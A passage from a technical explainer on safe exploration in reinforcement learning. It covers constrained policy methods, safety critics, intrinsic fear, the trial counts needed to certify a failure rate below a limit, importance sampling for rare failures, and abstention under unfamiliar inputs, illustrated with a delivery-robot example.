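A harder version added limits on the concentrations of two substances in the tank. The inflow rates still followed a normal distribution, but the concentrations in the inflow did not. The lowest risk the algorithm reached was 0.062, so none of the policies it found would have met a limit of 0.01. Geibel and Wysotzki expected more measurements to lower the risk. They acknowledged that learning with networks can be slow or fail to converge, and that nobody can guarantee the result beforehand, although a designer can test the finished policy.

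### The failures come first

García and Fernández base their objection, that the agent must visit error states repeatedly before it can avoid them, on their own experiments. In an earlier paper, *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning* (2014), they ran Geibel and Wysotzki's method on several simulated tasks. In a helicopter task, the agent learned the risk function only at around episode 3,000 of 5,000, after which crashes fell considerably. In a pole-balancing task, it took until around episode 6,000 of 12,000. In both tasks, they were comparing Geibel and Wysotzki's method with a method of their own, which started from a safe policy and had fewer failures.

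Their third result shows the opposite problem. In a business simulator where the error state was bankruptcy, the agent did not go bankrupt often enough in 100 episodes to learn the risk function at all. An agent can therefore fail more often than its designer would like and still not have enough failures to learn from.

These helicopters were simulated, and Ray, Achiam and Amodei accept in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that dangerous exploration is usually no concern when all training takes place in a simulator. But they expected training to move into the real world, because some things, above all interaction with people, are hard to simulate. For a designer who has to train in the real world, 3,000 simulated episodes are a forecast of what a real helicopter would have to go through.

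### Constrained learning with neural networks

Later methods apply the same approach to robots with many sensors and joints, where a network must replace both tables. Lagrangian methods adjust a multiplier on cost, $\lambda$, which plays the same role as $1/\xi$. However, they can approach the limit from the opposite side. Geibel and Wysotzki start with all the weight on safety and gradually relax it, whereas a Lagrangian agent whose multiplier starts low pursues reward first and becomes careful only after it has incurred costs.

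Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) is designed instead to stay within the limit at every update. It recomputes the penalty each time and keeps the new policy close to the old one, so that data from the old policy can be used to predict the new one's cost. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) shows that, in theory, each such update improves the return and satisfies the constraints. The practical algorithm approximates these updates, so it satisfies the constraints only approximately.

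OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) is a suite of simulated tasks for testing whether agents respect safety constraints while they train. A robot (a simple point, a car or a four-legged walker) has to reach a goal, press buttons or push a box. Hazards, fragile vases, pillars and moving objects are in its way, and their layout changes every episode. Each step with an unsafe contact has a cost of 1. Ray and colleagues compared five algorithms on the 18 tasks with constraints, including two standard methods that ignore cost, PPO and TRPO. The table gives each average as a percentage of PPO's.

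| Algorithm | Return of the final policy | Cost above the limit, final policy | Cost per step over all of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| TRPO | 109.4% | 113.2% | 100.4% |
| CPO | 78.4% | 59.3% | 64.6% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 24% | 2.6% | 24.5% |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 33.1% | 1.8% | 26.5% |

By the end of training, the Lagrangian agents had almost eliminated the cost above the limit, but they had also lost two thirds or more of the return. Over all of training, they still made about a quarter as many unsafe contacts per step as PPO. The difference between the last two columns doesn't show how much worse training was than the result, because the first measures only cost above the limit, while the second counts every unsafe contact, including permitted ones. Although CPO has a guarantee at each update, its final policies surprisingly kept about 59% of PPO's excess cost.

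Ray and colleagues point out that averaging cost over a very long training run can hide early failures, and that a run with large swings in cost can have the same average as a steady one. A designer who has to pay for repairs should multiply the average cost per step by the number of steps to get the total, and look at when the costs occurred.

### Overestimating the risk on purpose

When a network has seen little data, its risk estimates may be far too low. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) pushes these estimates upwards in its safety critic, a network that estimates $\rho(s,a)$. An extra training term raises the estimates for actions that the current policy would choose and lowers them for actions in the recorded data. The two effects largely cancel for familiar actions, but if the policy favours an action it has rarely tried, the critic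 estimates a higher risk than the data alone would suggest.

The critic also filters what the agent does. Before each step, the agent draws actions from its policy, up to 100 times, and looks for one whose estimated risk is below a threshold:

$$\varepsilon = (1-\gamma)\,(\omega - f)$$

Here $f$ is the frequency of failures in the previous round of training. With $\gamma$ at 0.99, a limit of 0.03 and $f$ at 0.01, the threshold is 0.0002. If $f$ exceeds the limit, the threshold becomes negative and no probability can meet it. The agent must still act, so it takes the drawn action with the lowest estimate.

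Bharadhwaj and colleagues proved that with high probability, the risk of each new policy is at most

$$\omega + \zeta - \frac{\Delta}{1-\gamma} + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon_C}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

The error $\zeta$ comes from measuring failures on a limited number of samples, $\Delta$ is the critic's average overestimate, and $\delta$ limits how much the policy may change in one update. The last factor, $\epsilon_C$, is the largest difference that the new policy's choice of action makes to the risk in any state. The formula shows why slow changes and overestimates both help, but the bound isn't always useful. With $\gamma$ at 0.99 and $\delta$ at 0.01, the last term is 1,400 times $\epsilon_C$. Unless $\epsilon_C$ is tiny or the overestimate is large, the bound is greater than 1, so any probability satisfies it.

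Bharadhwaj and colleagues tested the safety critic on five simulated tasks, such as driving a car through a maze with traps and pushing a block across a table without toppling it. Compared with earlier methods, it reduced the rate of catastrophic failures during training by up to 50%, and its final rewards were at least as high. It came close to zero failures much sooner than CPO did. Stricter limits led to fewer failures but slower learning.

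The agent received no warning signal in these tasks, only a notice that a failure had occurred. The researchers say that zero failures are impossible in this setting if all the data comes from the agent's own training, since it must fail a few times to learn what failure is. Even with the limit set to 0, there were quite a few failures, mostly early on, when the critic was still inaccurate. Average failures fell below the chosen limit after about 500 episodes. The conservative critic thus reduces failures when the agent learns the risk by visiting error states, but it cannot prevent the first ones unless the designer can supply data from elsewhere.

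### Recent results, during training and after it

Many current benchmarks use Safety Gymnasium, the successor to Safety Gym. The violations they count are often much milder than error states. *SB-TRPO* (2025) describes violations such as touching a hazard, moving an object, leaving a safe region or exceeding a speed limit. In *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025), episodes last 1,000 steps and the cost limit is 25. If each unsafe step has a cost of 1, an agent could spend 25 steps of every episode in a hazard and still comply. That limit may be acceptable for minor damage such as a scuffed bumper, but not for the delivery robot's falls.

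Even such limits can be hard to meet. In the same paper's tests, two established algorithms, PCPO and IPO, achieved higher returns than the new method but did not find a policy within the limit. *Vision--Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) reports results for trained policies on a simulated car task in another suite, Bullet Safety-Gym. PPO-Lagrangian still had a catastrophe rate of 13.2% and a violation rate of 20.8%, pooled over agents trained for one or two million steps. A version with added signals from a vision-language model, which interprets images and text, had rates of 12.7% and 19.8%, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. These rates were measured after training, so they don't show how often the cars crashed while learning, but they do show that accepting failures in training doesn't necessarily produce a safe policy.

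The best recent results in reducing violations during training come from agents that don't have to discover every danger themselves. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) reports that filtering the agents' actions greatly reduced or eliminated violations during training in Safety Gymnasium. These agents performed as well as or better than those trained with ordinary constrained methods. But a filter can only block actions it can already identify as dangerous, so somebody has to obtain that knowledge before training starts.

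### How a network forgets rare disasters

An agent that has learned about a danger by failing may also forget it. If the agent keeps its value estimates in a table, the estimate for a dangerous action stays the same until the agent tries that action again. A neural network uses the same weights for many states, so training on one state can change its estimates for others. Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2016), in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, describe how this can lead the agent back to danger. Once the agent avoids disasters, they make up a shrinking share of its training data. The network gradually loses its low estimates for the states that lead to disasters, and the policy can then drift back to those states.

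A larger penalty does not solve this. Agents of this kind usually learn from a buffer of stored experiences, and the penalty has no effect on the network once the disasters drop out of it. Keeping all past experience only delays the problem, because the share of disasters still shrinks towards zero.

Lipton and colleagues demonstrated the effect with a simple game, Adventure Seeker. A player on a hill moves left or right, earns more reward the higher it stands, and falls to its death if it goes over the top. A standard deep Q-network, which uses a neural network to estimate returns, soon learned to stay near the top without falling. With further training, it began to always move right, and died. In the classic task of balancing a pole on a cart, the same kind of agent eventually failed at a constant rate.

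Their remedy, intrinsic fear, is a second network that predicts whether a disaster will follow within a few steps. After every disaster, the last few states before it go into a "danger" buffer that the agent never empties, and the states from safer periods go into another. The second network trains on equal numbers from each, so disasters remain half of its data however rare they become. The agent then subtracts the prediction $F(s')$, multiplied by a fear factor $\lambda$, from its learning target:

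$$r + \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - \lambda\,F(s')$$

In Adventure Seeker, all the agents with intrinsic fear stopped dying within 14 runs. But the warning has to come early enough for the agent to recover. In the pole task, some agents with a short warning period kept failing because the second network detected danger only in the last five moves. A period of 20 steps worked better. Showing the original network more of its past disasters did not help. Results were mixed on three Atari games, where every lost life counted as a disaster. The agent earned more reward in all three and lost fewer lives in Asteroids, but in Seaquest it lost lives about as often as before. Lipton and colleagues suggest that it may have been trading lives for points.

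The method assumes that the best policy rarely comes close to danger. Lipton and colleagues prove that if rewards lie between 0 and 1, the loss in average reward is at most $\lambda$ times the probability that the best policy is in a danger state. In Adventure Seeker they set $\lambda$ to 40, so if the best policy spends 1% of its time in danger states, the loss could be as much as 0.4 per step, out of a maximum reward of 1.

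The fear score also isn't a risk that a designer can compare with a limit. Suppose the delivery robot has only ever taken the short route. Both buffers then contain the same situation, one from trips that ended in falls and the other from trips that did not. The second network is trained on equal numbers of examples from each buffer, so it learns a score of 0.5 whether $p$ is 0.005 or 0.03. Intrinsic fear can preserve the information that robots fall on the short route, but the designer still needs a separate record of how often they fall to apply a limit of 0.01.

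## Counting the trials and failures an estimate needs

How long that record must be depends on how rare falls are and how sure the designer wants to be. The designer can work this out before the robot's first trip and use it to judge whether learning from failures is practical.

### Estimating a risk

If the robot takes the short route $n$ times and falls $k$ times, its estimate of $p$ is $k/n$. The standard error is the typical gap between such an estimate and the true value. As a fraction of $p$, it is

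$$\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{np}}\approx\frac{1}{\sqrt{np}}$$

Since $np$ is the expected number of falls, the relative precision depends almost entirely on how many falls the robot has had. A standard error of 20% of $p$ takes about 25 falls, and therefore about $25/p$ trips, which is roughly 830 if $p$ is 0.03 and 5,000 if $p$ is 0.005. Halving the error to 10% takes about 100 falls.

A rarer danger therefore takes longer to measure but requires the same number of failures. Twenty-five falls may be acceptable for a robot that a technician can stand up again, but few laboratories can afford 25 helicopter crashes. The number of failures needed also grows in proportion to the number of unknown risks. Estimating the risks of 400 state-action pairs separately would take 10,000 failures, although Geibel and Wysotzki's algorithm can use fewer because it bases each estimate partly on those for later states.

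### Showing that a risk is below the limit

The robot's designer only needs to know whether $p$ is below 0.01. The simplest test is a run of trips without a fall. If $p$ were 0.01, the probability of $n$ safe trips in a row would be $0.99^n$, which first drops below 5% at $n=299$. So after 299 trips without a fall, the designer can be 95% confident that $p$ is below 0.01. A common rule of thumb, dividing 3 by the limit, gives 300. Process Excellence Network, an industry website, also gives 299 as the exact number.

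This test rejects many routes that are safe enough. If $p$ is 0.005, the short route passes only about 22% of the time ($0.995^{299}$), and the robot gives up a permitted route the other 78% of the time. If $p$ is 0.03, the route passes only about once in 9,000 tests, but running all 299 trips would cause about 9 falls. The designer can avoid most of them by stopping at the first fall, which comes after about 33 trips on average.

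A test that passes good routes more often has to permit some falls, so it needs more trips. The designer gets the same 95% confidence from 473 trips with at most one fall, and a route with $p=0.005$ passes that test about 32% of the time. Running 1,950 trips and permitting up to 12 falls would raise this to about 81%, but the robot would then fall about 10 times on a route that was safe enough from the start.

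These figures assume that every trip has the same probability of a fall and that one trip doesn't affect the next. If the floor is wet only in winter, 299 safe trips in July are weak evidence that trips in January will be safe.

### Dropping an action at its first harm

The failure-free test treats a route as unacceptable until the evidence shows otherwise. *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2021) instead lets an agent use each action until the evidence counts against it, and calculates how many unsafe trials this leads to. The paper begins with a bandit problem, in which the agent repeatedly chooses from the same list of actions and has no changing state to track. Each action $a$ causes harm with an unknown probability $\mu_a$.

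Suppose that any possibility of harm disqualifies an action. The agent then drops each action the first time it causes harm. It never drops a harmless action by mistake, and an action with harm probability $\mu$ lasts for $1/\mu$ trials on average. The expected exposure therefore has a limit:

$$E(\text{exposure})\ \le\ \sum_{\text{unsafe } a}\frac{1}{\mu_a}$$

With three unsafe actions whose harm probabilities are 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001, the limit is 10 + 100 + 1,000 = 1,110 unsafe trials. However long the agent continues, it suffers at most three harms, one from each action. The least dangerous action accounts for nine tenths of the unsafe trials because it takes the most trials, on average, to cause harm.

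Castellano and colleagues contrast this finite exposure with regret, the reward an agent loses by not always choosing the best action, which grows without limit in ordinary bandit problems. But a finite exposure can still be very large. An action that causes harm once in a million trials can add as many as a million trials to the total. The agent also can't tell when it has found all the harmful actions, since one that has caused no harm so far may still be harmful.

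To predict when the agent will have found every unsafe action, the designer has to assume that each one has at least some minimum harm probability, $\mu_{\text{low}}$. If $M$ of $K$ actions are unsafe and the agent chooses uniformly among those it has not dropped, the expected number of trials is at most

$$\frac{1}{\mu_{\text{low}}}\left(M+(K-M)\Big(1+\frac{1}{2}+\dots+\frac{1}{M}\Big)\right)$$

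For ten actions, three of them unsafe, and a minimum of 0.001, this gives about 15,800 trials. Finding all three with 95% probability could take about 63,000. Castellano and colleagues replace the sum of fractions with $\log(M+1)$, which is smaller, so their bound is slightly too low.

### A test that tolerates some harm

Dropping actions at the first harm would also eliminate the short route if $p$ were 0.005, which the designer accepts. For a limit above zero, Castellano and colleagues adapt the sequential probability ratio test, a method by the statistician Abraham Wald that reviews the evidence after every trial. It compares two hypotheses about an action: that its harm probability is at the limit $\omega$, or that it is lower by a margin $\varepsilon$. After $k$ harms in $t$ trials, the action's score is

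$$\Lambda = k\log\frac{\omega}{\omega-\varepsilon} - (t-k)\log\frac{1-\omega+\varepsilon}{1-\omega}$$

The agent drops the action when the score reaches $\log(1/\alpha)$, where $\alpha$ is the designer's upper limit on the probability of dropping an action whose harm probability is at most $\omega-\varepsilon$.

Suppose the robot's limit is 0.01, its margin is 0.005 and $\alpha=0.05$. Each fall adds 0.69 to the score, each safe trip subtracts 0.005, and the robot drops the route when the score reaches 3.0. One fall in about 138 trips keeps the score level. If $p$ is 0.005, the robot falls once in 200 trips on average, so the score tends to drift down, and the robot has at most a 5% chance of ever dropping the route. If $p$ is 0.03, it falls once in 33 trips on average and the score climbs.

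Castellano and colleagues state that the test drops an unsafe action after at most $1+\log(1/\alpha)/\mathrm{kl}(\omega,\omega-\varepsilon)$ trials on average. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, kl, measures how easily data can distinguish the two probabilities. For the robot this gives 1,542 trips, which is too low. Their proof treats the last trial as an average one, but the test can stop only on a harm, which raises the score by much more than an average trial. The mistake is easiest to see when the margin is almost as large as the limit. The formula then gives about one trial, although the agent drops the action at its first harm, after $1/\mu$ trials on average. Allowing for the last harm gives

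$$E(T)\ \le\ \frac{\log(1/\alpha)+\log\frac{\omega}{\omega-\varepsilon}}{\mathrm{kl}(\omega,\omega-\varepsilon)}$$

This is about 1,900 trips and 19 falls for a route whose risk is just over the limit. A route with $p=0.03$ is easier to recognise as unsafe, so the robot drops it after at most about 230 trips and 7 falls on average.

The designer can shorten the test by accepting more mistakes. Raising $\alpha$ to 0.2 lowers the maximum from 1,900 to about 1,200. Halving the margin to 0.0025 raises the maximum to about 8,600. The test gives no guarantee for risks between 0.005 and 0.01, so the robot may keep or drop a route whose risk is 0.008.

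Castellano and colleagues simulated the test with 1,000 actions, a limit of 0.1 and harm probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 0.2. Larger values of $\alpha$ and wider margins led to fewer unsafe trials but made the agent discard more of the safe actions.

The table compares the procedures for the delivery robot. In the two pass-or-fail tests, the designer stops as soon as the route has failed.

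| Procedure | If $p$ = 0.005 | If $p$ = 0.03 |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate $p$ with a 20% standard error | 5,000 trips, 25 falls | 830 trips, 25 falls |
| 299 trips, no falls permitted | Passes 22% of the time | Fails after about 33 trips and 1 fall |
| 1,950 trips, up to 12 falls permitted | Passes 81% of the time, with about 10 falls | Fails after about 430 trips and 13 falls |
| Sequential test, margin 0.005, $\alpha$ = 0.05 | Robot keeps the route at least 95% of the time | Robot drops the route after at most about 230 trips and 7 falls, on average |

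The sequential test never establishes that an action is safe. It only lets the agent continue, so a robot using it on a route with $p=0.03$ exceeds its designer's risk limit on every trip until the score reaches 3.0.

### Harm that arrives late

In a task with several steps, the decisive mistake may come well before the harm. Castellano and colleagues call a state-action pair unsafe if no later behaviour can reduce the probability of harm to zero. Unlike the risk $\rho^\pi(s,a)$, this property doesn't depend on the agent's current policy, so the agent doesn't have to relearn it when its policy changes.

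The agent keeps a table, called a barrier function, in which every state-action pair starts out as safe. It marks a pair as unsafe if the action causes harm immediately or leads to a state where it has already marked every action as unsafe. Suppose a robot that steps onto a wet ramp can end up on a landing where any move may end in a fall. The robot has to discover the danger of each move on the landing before it can mark the step onto the ramp as unsafe.

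The longest such delay, in steps, is the lag $L$. If every possible transition has a probability of at least $\rho_{\min}$, the expected exposure is at most

$$(L+1)\,\frac{|S||A|}{\rho_{\min}}\,\log\big(|S||A|+1\big)$$

where $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions. With 100 states, 4 actions and a minimum probability of 0.01, the bound is about 480,000 unsafe trials for a lag of 1 and 1.4 million for a lag of 5. Castellano and colleagues concede that their bound is loose. It also assumes that the agent can try any action in any state on demand, which a simulator may allow but a real building does not.

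They argue that finding the unsafe actions is still much easier than finding the best policy, because a single harm is enough to show that an action is unsafe, whereas comparing returns requires precise estimates. The bound they cite for learning a nearly optimal policy contains the factor $1/(1-\gamma)^3$, which is a million when $\gamma$ is 0.99. Their own bound replaces this factor with $1/\rho_{\min}$, so the advantage disappears when the harmful transitions are rare enough.

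They also simulated a robot that moves around a walled square with an obstacle in the middle. It first learned the barrier over two million episodes, each of which ended after 100 steps or at a collision. With this barrier, an agent learning to reach a goal succeeded in all 100 test runs, while an ordinary Q-learning agent succeeded in only 49 of 100 after 50,000 episodes. This comparison leaves out the collisions that occurred while the robot learned the barrier. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a barrier helps an agent that already has one, but it provides little evidence about whether that benefit justifies the episodes and collisions needed to learn the barrier.

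### Mapping only the dangers near the intended policy

A barrier covers every state and action, including many that the agent would never choose. In *On exploration requirements for learning safety constraints*, Massiani, Heim and Trimpe (2021) work out how much of this coverage a designer can skip if the intended policy is already fixed. Their controller takes the intended action when it is safe and otherwise takes the closest safe action.

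Suppose the robot intends to take a corner at 1 metre per second, but it skids at any speed above 0.6. The closest safe speed is 0.6, a change of 0.4. The robot therefore has to know that speeds above 0.6 and up to 1.4 are dangerous, because they are at least as close to the intended speed as 0.6 is. It doesn't need to know what happens at 2 metres per second, because that speed is further from the intended one.

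Massiani and colleagues call the dangerous actions in this range the critical set. They prove that a learned constraint produces the right controller exactly when it permits the closest safe action and excludes the critical set. The constraint may be wrong about every other action, even permitting disastrous ones, because the controller will not choose them. The agent needs no special exploration, because following the intended policy as closely as its current constraint allows leads it to test the critical actions until it has excluded them.

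The researchers tried this on a simulated hovering craft with one position and one control. In 20 episodes the agent took 196 actions and failed four times, the last time in episode 15. Its constraint still excluded 43% of the safe actions, but the controller's actions differed from the best ones by an average of only 2% of the control's range. When they replaced the intended policy with random actions, every dangerous action became critical, and the agent had to learn nearly the whole safe set.

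Two features of this setting kept the number of failures low. The craft always responds to an action in the same way, so one failure is enough to show that the action is dangerous. Where harm depends on chance, the agent would need the sample sizes above for each critical action. The intended policy also stayed the same, whereas a reinforcement learning agent keeps changing its policy, which also changes the critical set. Massiani and colleagues say that the effect of such changes on the number of samples still needs clarification.

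### Testing a finished agent

The same arithmetic applies to checking a policy after training. If the designer freezes the policy and the robot completes 299 representative trips without a fall, its risk per trip is below 0.01 with 95% confidence. Further training changes the policy and invalidates the test. Testing many policies and keeping whichever passes also invalidates it. If 20 policies each have a true risk of 0.01, the probability that at least one passes is about 64%.

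For very rare harms, the number of trials becomes impractical. RAND, an American research organisation, asked whether test drives could establish the safety of self-driving cars, using human drivers as the benchmark. In the United States, human driving causes 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports that demonstrating that rate with 95% confidence would take 275 million miles without a failure, which is again 3 divided by the limit. Estimating the rate to within 20%, with the same confidence, would take 8.8 billion miles, which GlobalSpec, an engineering publisher, gives as 400 years of continuous driving for a fleet of 100 cars. At the human rate, those miles would include about 96 deaths. This is more than 25 because being within 20% of the truth 95% of the time requires a standard error of about 10%.

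Testing in a simulator avoids real harm but still takes time. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (He, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tested a simulated four-legged robot that failed in about 3.6 of every 10,000 runs. At that rate, ordinary testing takes about 2,800 runs to produce one failure and 280,000 to produce 100.

### Making failures more common in tests

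Importance sampling reduces the number of runs needed by testing the agent under harder conditions and correcting for the difference. If $P(x)$ is the probability of condition $x$ in normal use and $q(x)$ is its probability in the test, each failure under $x$ has weight $P(x)/q(x)$. The average of these weighted failures over all test runs is an unbiased estimate of the true failure rate, provided the test includes every condition in which the agent can fail.

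Suppose the floor is wet on 1% of the robot's trips, and the robot falls on half of those trips and on no others. Its risk is 0.005. The designer can wet the floor for half of 100 test trips and expect about 25 falls. Each fall has a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, so the estimate is $25\times0.02/100 = 0.005$. The standard error is about 17% of the estimate, and ordinary testing would need thousands of trips to be as precise. Importance sampling reduces the number of trials needed but not the number of failures, since the robot still falls 25 times. To use it here, the designer has to suspect that wet floors matter and know how often the floor is wet.

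That second requirement brings back part of the circular problem, because choosing informative tests takes some knowledge of how the agent fails. Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024) call this a chicken-and-egg problem in *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*. Their method learns from near misses as well as failures. It scores each simulated run by how close it came to failing, and trains a network to choose disturbances, such as a gust or a sensor error, that bring the system closer to failure from its current state.

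The tests covered four simulated systems, including a car approaching a pedestrian and a device that stops a fighter aircraft from hitting the ground. The true failure rates were between 2 and 7 in 100,000. With 50,000 runs, the method's average error was between 6% and 18%, compared with 28% to 81% for ordinary sampling. In a test on a pendulum that could fall to either side, an older form of importance sampling that did not use the system's current state found only one of the two directions and underestimated the failure rate by about half.

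The main danger of these methods is missing a kind of failure. If the delivery robot also fell on 0.1% of dry trips, its true risk would be about 0.006. The 50 dry test trips would usually include no fall, and the estimate would stay near 0.005. In about one test in 20, they would include one fall, with a weight of 1.98, and the estimate would jump to about 0.025. In *Robust Importance Sampling for Rare Events via Constrained Gaussian Mixtures*, Lorek, Nowak and colleagues (2026) warn that without safeguards the variance of such estimates can be infinite, and that even a finite variance doesn't make them stable when the number of runs is fixed.

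A common safeguard is to mix ordinary conditions into the test. If a tenth of the runs come from normal use, no failure can have a weight above 10. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) applies this to language models with very low error rates. A designer with a risk limit needs an upper bound on the risk as well as an estimate. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) derives a bound that holds with high confidence for a chosen set of starting states.

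He and colleagues used importance sampling in simulation and on a real robot. In about 120,000 simulated runs, their original walking policy failed at least 681 times, compared with the roughly 43 failures that ordinary testing would have produced. They could run only 50 trials on the real robot, an arm that picks up a banana and puts it on a plate, and the weights were so uneven that these trials gave about as much information as 12 equally weighted ones. They estimated the improved system's failure rate at 3.7%, with a 95% interval from 1.3% to 6.6%. Because this testing is designed to produce more failures, it can also cause more collisions and dropped objects, so the researchers limited the disturbances and kept people away from the arm.

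## Choosing an assumption that replaces dangerous trials

A test that permits no falls ends when the first one happens, so it can't prevent that fall. If even one failure is unacceptable, the agent has to know something about a dangerous action before trying it, and the designer has to assume that knowledge or get it from another source.

### The Heaven or Hell problem

A small example proves that this is unavoidable. An agent must choose between two actions it has never tried. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) calls this the "Heaven or Hell" problem. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) credits an earlier version to Marcus Hutter.

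Suppose Heaven gives a reward of 1 per step and Hell gives 0, and the agent goes left with probability $q$. Over $T$ steps it loses $(1-q)T$ on average if Heaven is on the left, and $qT$ if Heaven is on the right. At least one of these losses is $T/2$ or more for any $q$. A better learning rule wouldn't help, because the agent gets its first evidence only after making a choice it can't undo. Liaw and Plaut (2026), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, describe a harsher version in which one action is unboundedly good and the other unboundedly bad, so the loss from a wrong guess has no upper limit.

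Caution doesn't help either, since both actions are equally unfamiliar. The agent could avoid Hell if it knew of a third action that did no harm, such as staying where it is. But that knowledge would have to come from outside, and an agent that always stayed put would never reach Heaven. The delivery robot has had such knowledge from the start, because its designer knows that it never falls on the long route.

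### Acting or abstaining

In Liaw and Plaut's main model, the agent does have a harmless action. In each of $T$ rounds, it sees an input $x$, a list of $n$ numbers that describes the situation, and either abstains or acts by following a policy it learned earlier. If it abstains, it gets a reward of 0 and doesn't learn what acting would have earned. Acting earns at most 1 but can lose any amount. The point where all $n$ numbers are 0 represents the conditions in which the policy works well, and acting there has a positive reward. The distance $\|x\|$ from that point measures how unfamiliar an input is.

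Liaw and Plaut also assume that the average reward for acting, $r(x)$, is smooth in the following sense, called Lipschitz continuity:

$$|r(x)-r(x')|\le L\,\|x-x'\|$$

The rewards for two inputs a distance of 1 apart can differ by at most $L$. For the delivery robot, $x$ might be the depth of water on the floor in millimetres, with 0 for the dry floor it trained on. If $L$ is 1, a trip through 5 mm of water loses less than 5 on average, in units where a perfect trip earns 1.

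Liaw and Plaut prove two negative results. The first concerns an agent that always acts in the first round, whatever the input. Suppose that $r(x)=1-L\|x\|$. Abstaining would have earned 0, so acting on the first input $x_1$ costs the agent at least $L\|x_1\|-1$ in regret. Later rounds can't reduce this, because regret in any round is never negative. Therefore

$$E(\text{regret})\ \ge\ L\,E\|x_1\| - 1$$

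Some distributions produce extreme values so often that $E\|x_1\|$ is infinite, although every single distance is finite. In the Cauchy distribution, for example, the probability of a distance beyond $R$ falls only in proportion to $1/R$. With such inputs, the agent's expected regret is infinite after one round. The same argument applies to an agent that acts in the first round with some fixed probability, or that abstains for a fixed number of rounds and then acts regardless of the input. It does not apply when the average distance is finite, because the expected regret from acting on the first input is then finite too, though it may be very large.

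The second result concerns inputs that are all far from familiar ones. Suppose every input is at distance $T$ from the familiar point, and consider two possible reward functions. In the good case, acting always earns 1. In the bad case, it earns $1-L\|x\|$, which is $1-LT$ for these inputs. Both functions are smooth and equal 1 at the familiar point.

Until the agent first acts, it sees exactly the same thing in both cases, so the probability $q$ that it ever acts is also the same. If it acts in the bad case, it loses at least $LT-1$. If it never acts in the good case, it loses $T$. The average of its expected losses in the two cases is at least

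$$\tfrac12\big[q\,(LT-1)+(1-q)\,T\big]\ \ge\ \tfrac12\min(LT-1,\ T)$$

and its loss in one of the cases must be at least this large. With $L=1$ and 1,000 rounds, that is about 500. The loss grows in proportion to the number of rounds, so no algorithm can guarantee that the average loss per round shrinks towards zero. Liaw and Plaut's own proof ends with a slip. It multiplies by the smaller of $q$ and $1-q$, which is 0 for an agent that is certain to act or certain not to. The weighted average above repairs that step, and the theorem stands.

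### What smoothness buys

The two results leave room for an agent that acts only on inputs that are not too unfamiliar. Liaw and Plaut's algorithm draws a trusted region of radius $\ln T$ around the familiar point and always abstains outside it. It divides the region into cubes with sides of length $w=T^{-1/(n+2)}$. For each cube, the agent records how often it has acted there, $k$, and the average reward it received, $\hat\mu$. It stops acting in a cube for good once

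$$\hat\mu+\gamma(k)+L\sqrt{n}\,w<0$$

The margin $\gamma(k)$ allows for chance variation and shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{k}$. The last term allows for differences in reward within the cube, whose diagonal is $\sqrt{n}\,w$. The agent is therefore pessimistic about distant inputs but optimistic about nearby ones, where it keeps acting until it has strong evidence of harm.

The agent can tolerate this because smoothness limits the loss from a mistake. Acting earns a positive reward at the familiar point, so acting at distance $d$ loses at most $Ld$ on average. In a run of 500,000 rounds, the trusted region has a radius of about 13. If $L$ is 1, a single mistake loses at most about 13 on average, which the agent can make up for in the remaining rounds. Smoothness also lets the agent apply what it learns from one trial to every other input in the same cube.

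Such mistakes may still be larger than the designer can tolerate. The radius $\ln T$ does not depend on $L$, so if $L$ were 1,000, one trial could lose 13,000. A designer who can tolerate losing at most $D$ in one trial would need a radius of $D/L$ instead. One who can't tolerate any expected loss would have to start within $r(0)/L$ of the familiar point, where smoothness guarantees that acting does no harm on average, and extend the region only as trials justify it.

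Liaw and Plaut prove that the algorithm's expected regret is at most of order

$$(L+\sigma^2)\,T^{\frac{n+1}{n+2}}(\ln T)^{n+1}+T\,\Pr\big(\|x\|\ge\ln T\big)$$

where $\sigma^2$ measures the noise in the rewards. The first term covers mistakes inside the trusted region, and the second covers opportunities that the agent misses outside it. For any fixed distribution of inputs, the average regret per round goes to zero, but it does so very slowly when $n$ is large. Apart from the logarithms, halving the first term's contribution per round takes $2^{n+2}$ times as many rounds. That is 8 times as many if one number describes the situation and 4,096 times as many if ten do.

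For 500,000 rounds, the trusted region contains about 2,100 cubes in one dimension, 380,000 in two and 25 million in three, so in three dimensions the agent could not visit most of them even once. A camera image of a robot's surroundings has thousands of dimensions, so this method would need a much shorter description of the situation.

Liaw and Plaut simulated the cautious algorithm in one dimension, alongside a standard one that ignores how unfamiliar an input is. The inputs followed either a normal distribution, which rarely produces extreme values, or a Cauchy distribution, which produces them more often. The reward for acting was either 1 for every input or $1-|x|$ for input $x$. Both algorithms did well in three of the four combinations. With Cauchy inputs and a reward of $1-|x|$, the cautious algorithm still did well, but the standard one suffered enormous losses. Liaw and Plaut found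 no other risk-sensitive algorithm that allowed a fair comparison, so the simulations show that caution helps but can't establish whether this form of caution is the best.

The agent must know $L$ and $\sigma^2$ in advance, and smoothness depends on how the designer describes the situation. In an example from Plaut and colleagues, spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm on an X-ray usually carry similar cancer risks. But if the risk jumped at 3 mm, a description that used only size would place cases with very different risks close together. Abstaining must also be harmless, as it is for a delivery robot that can wait at its dock but not for a helicopter in flight.

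### Agents that must become optimal everywhere

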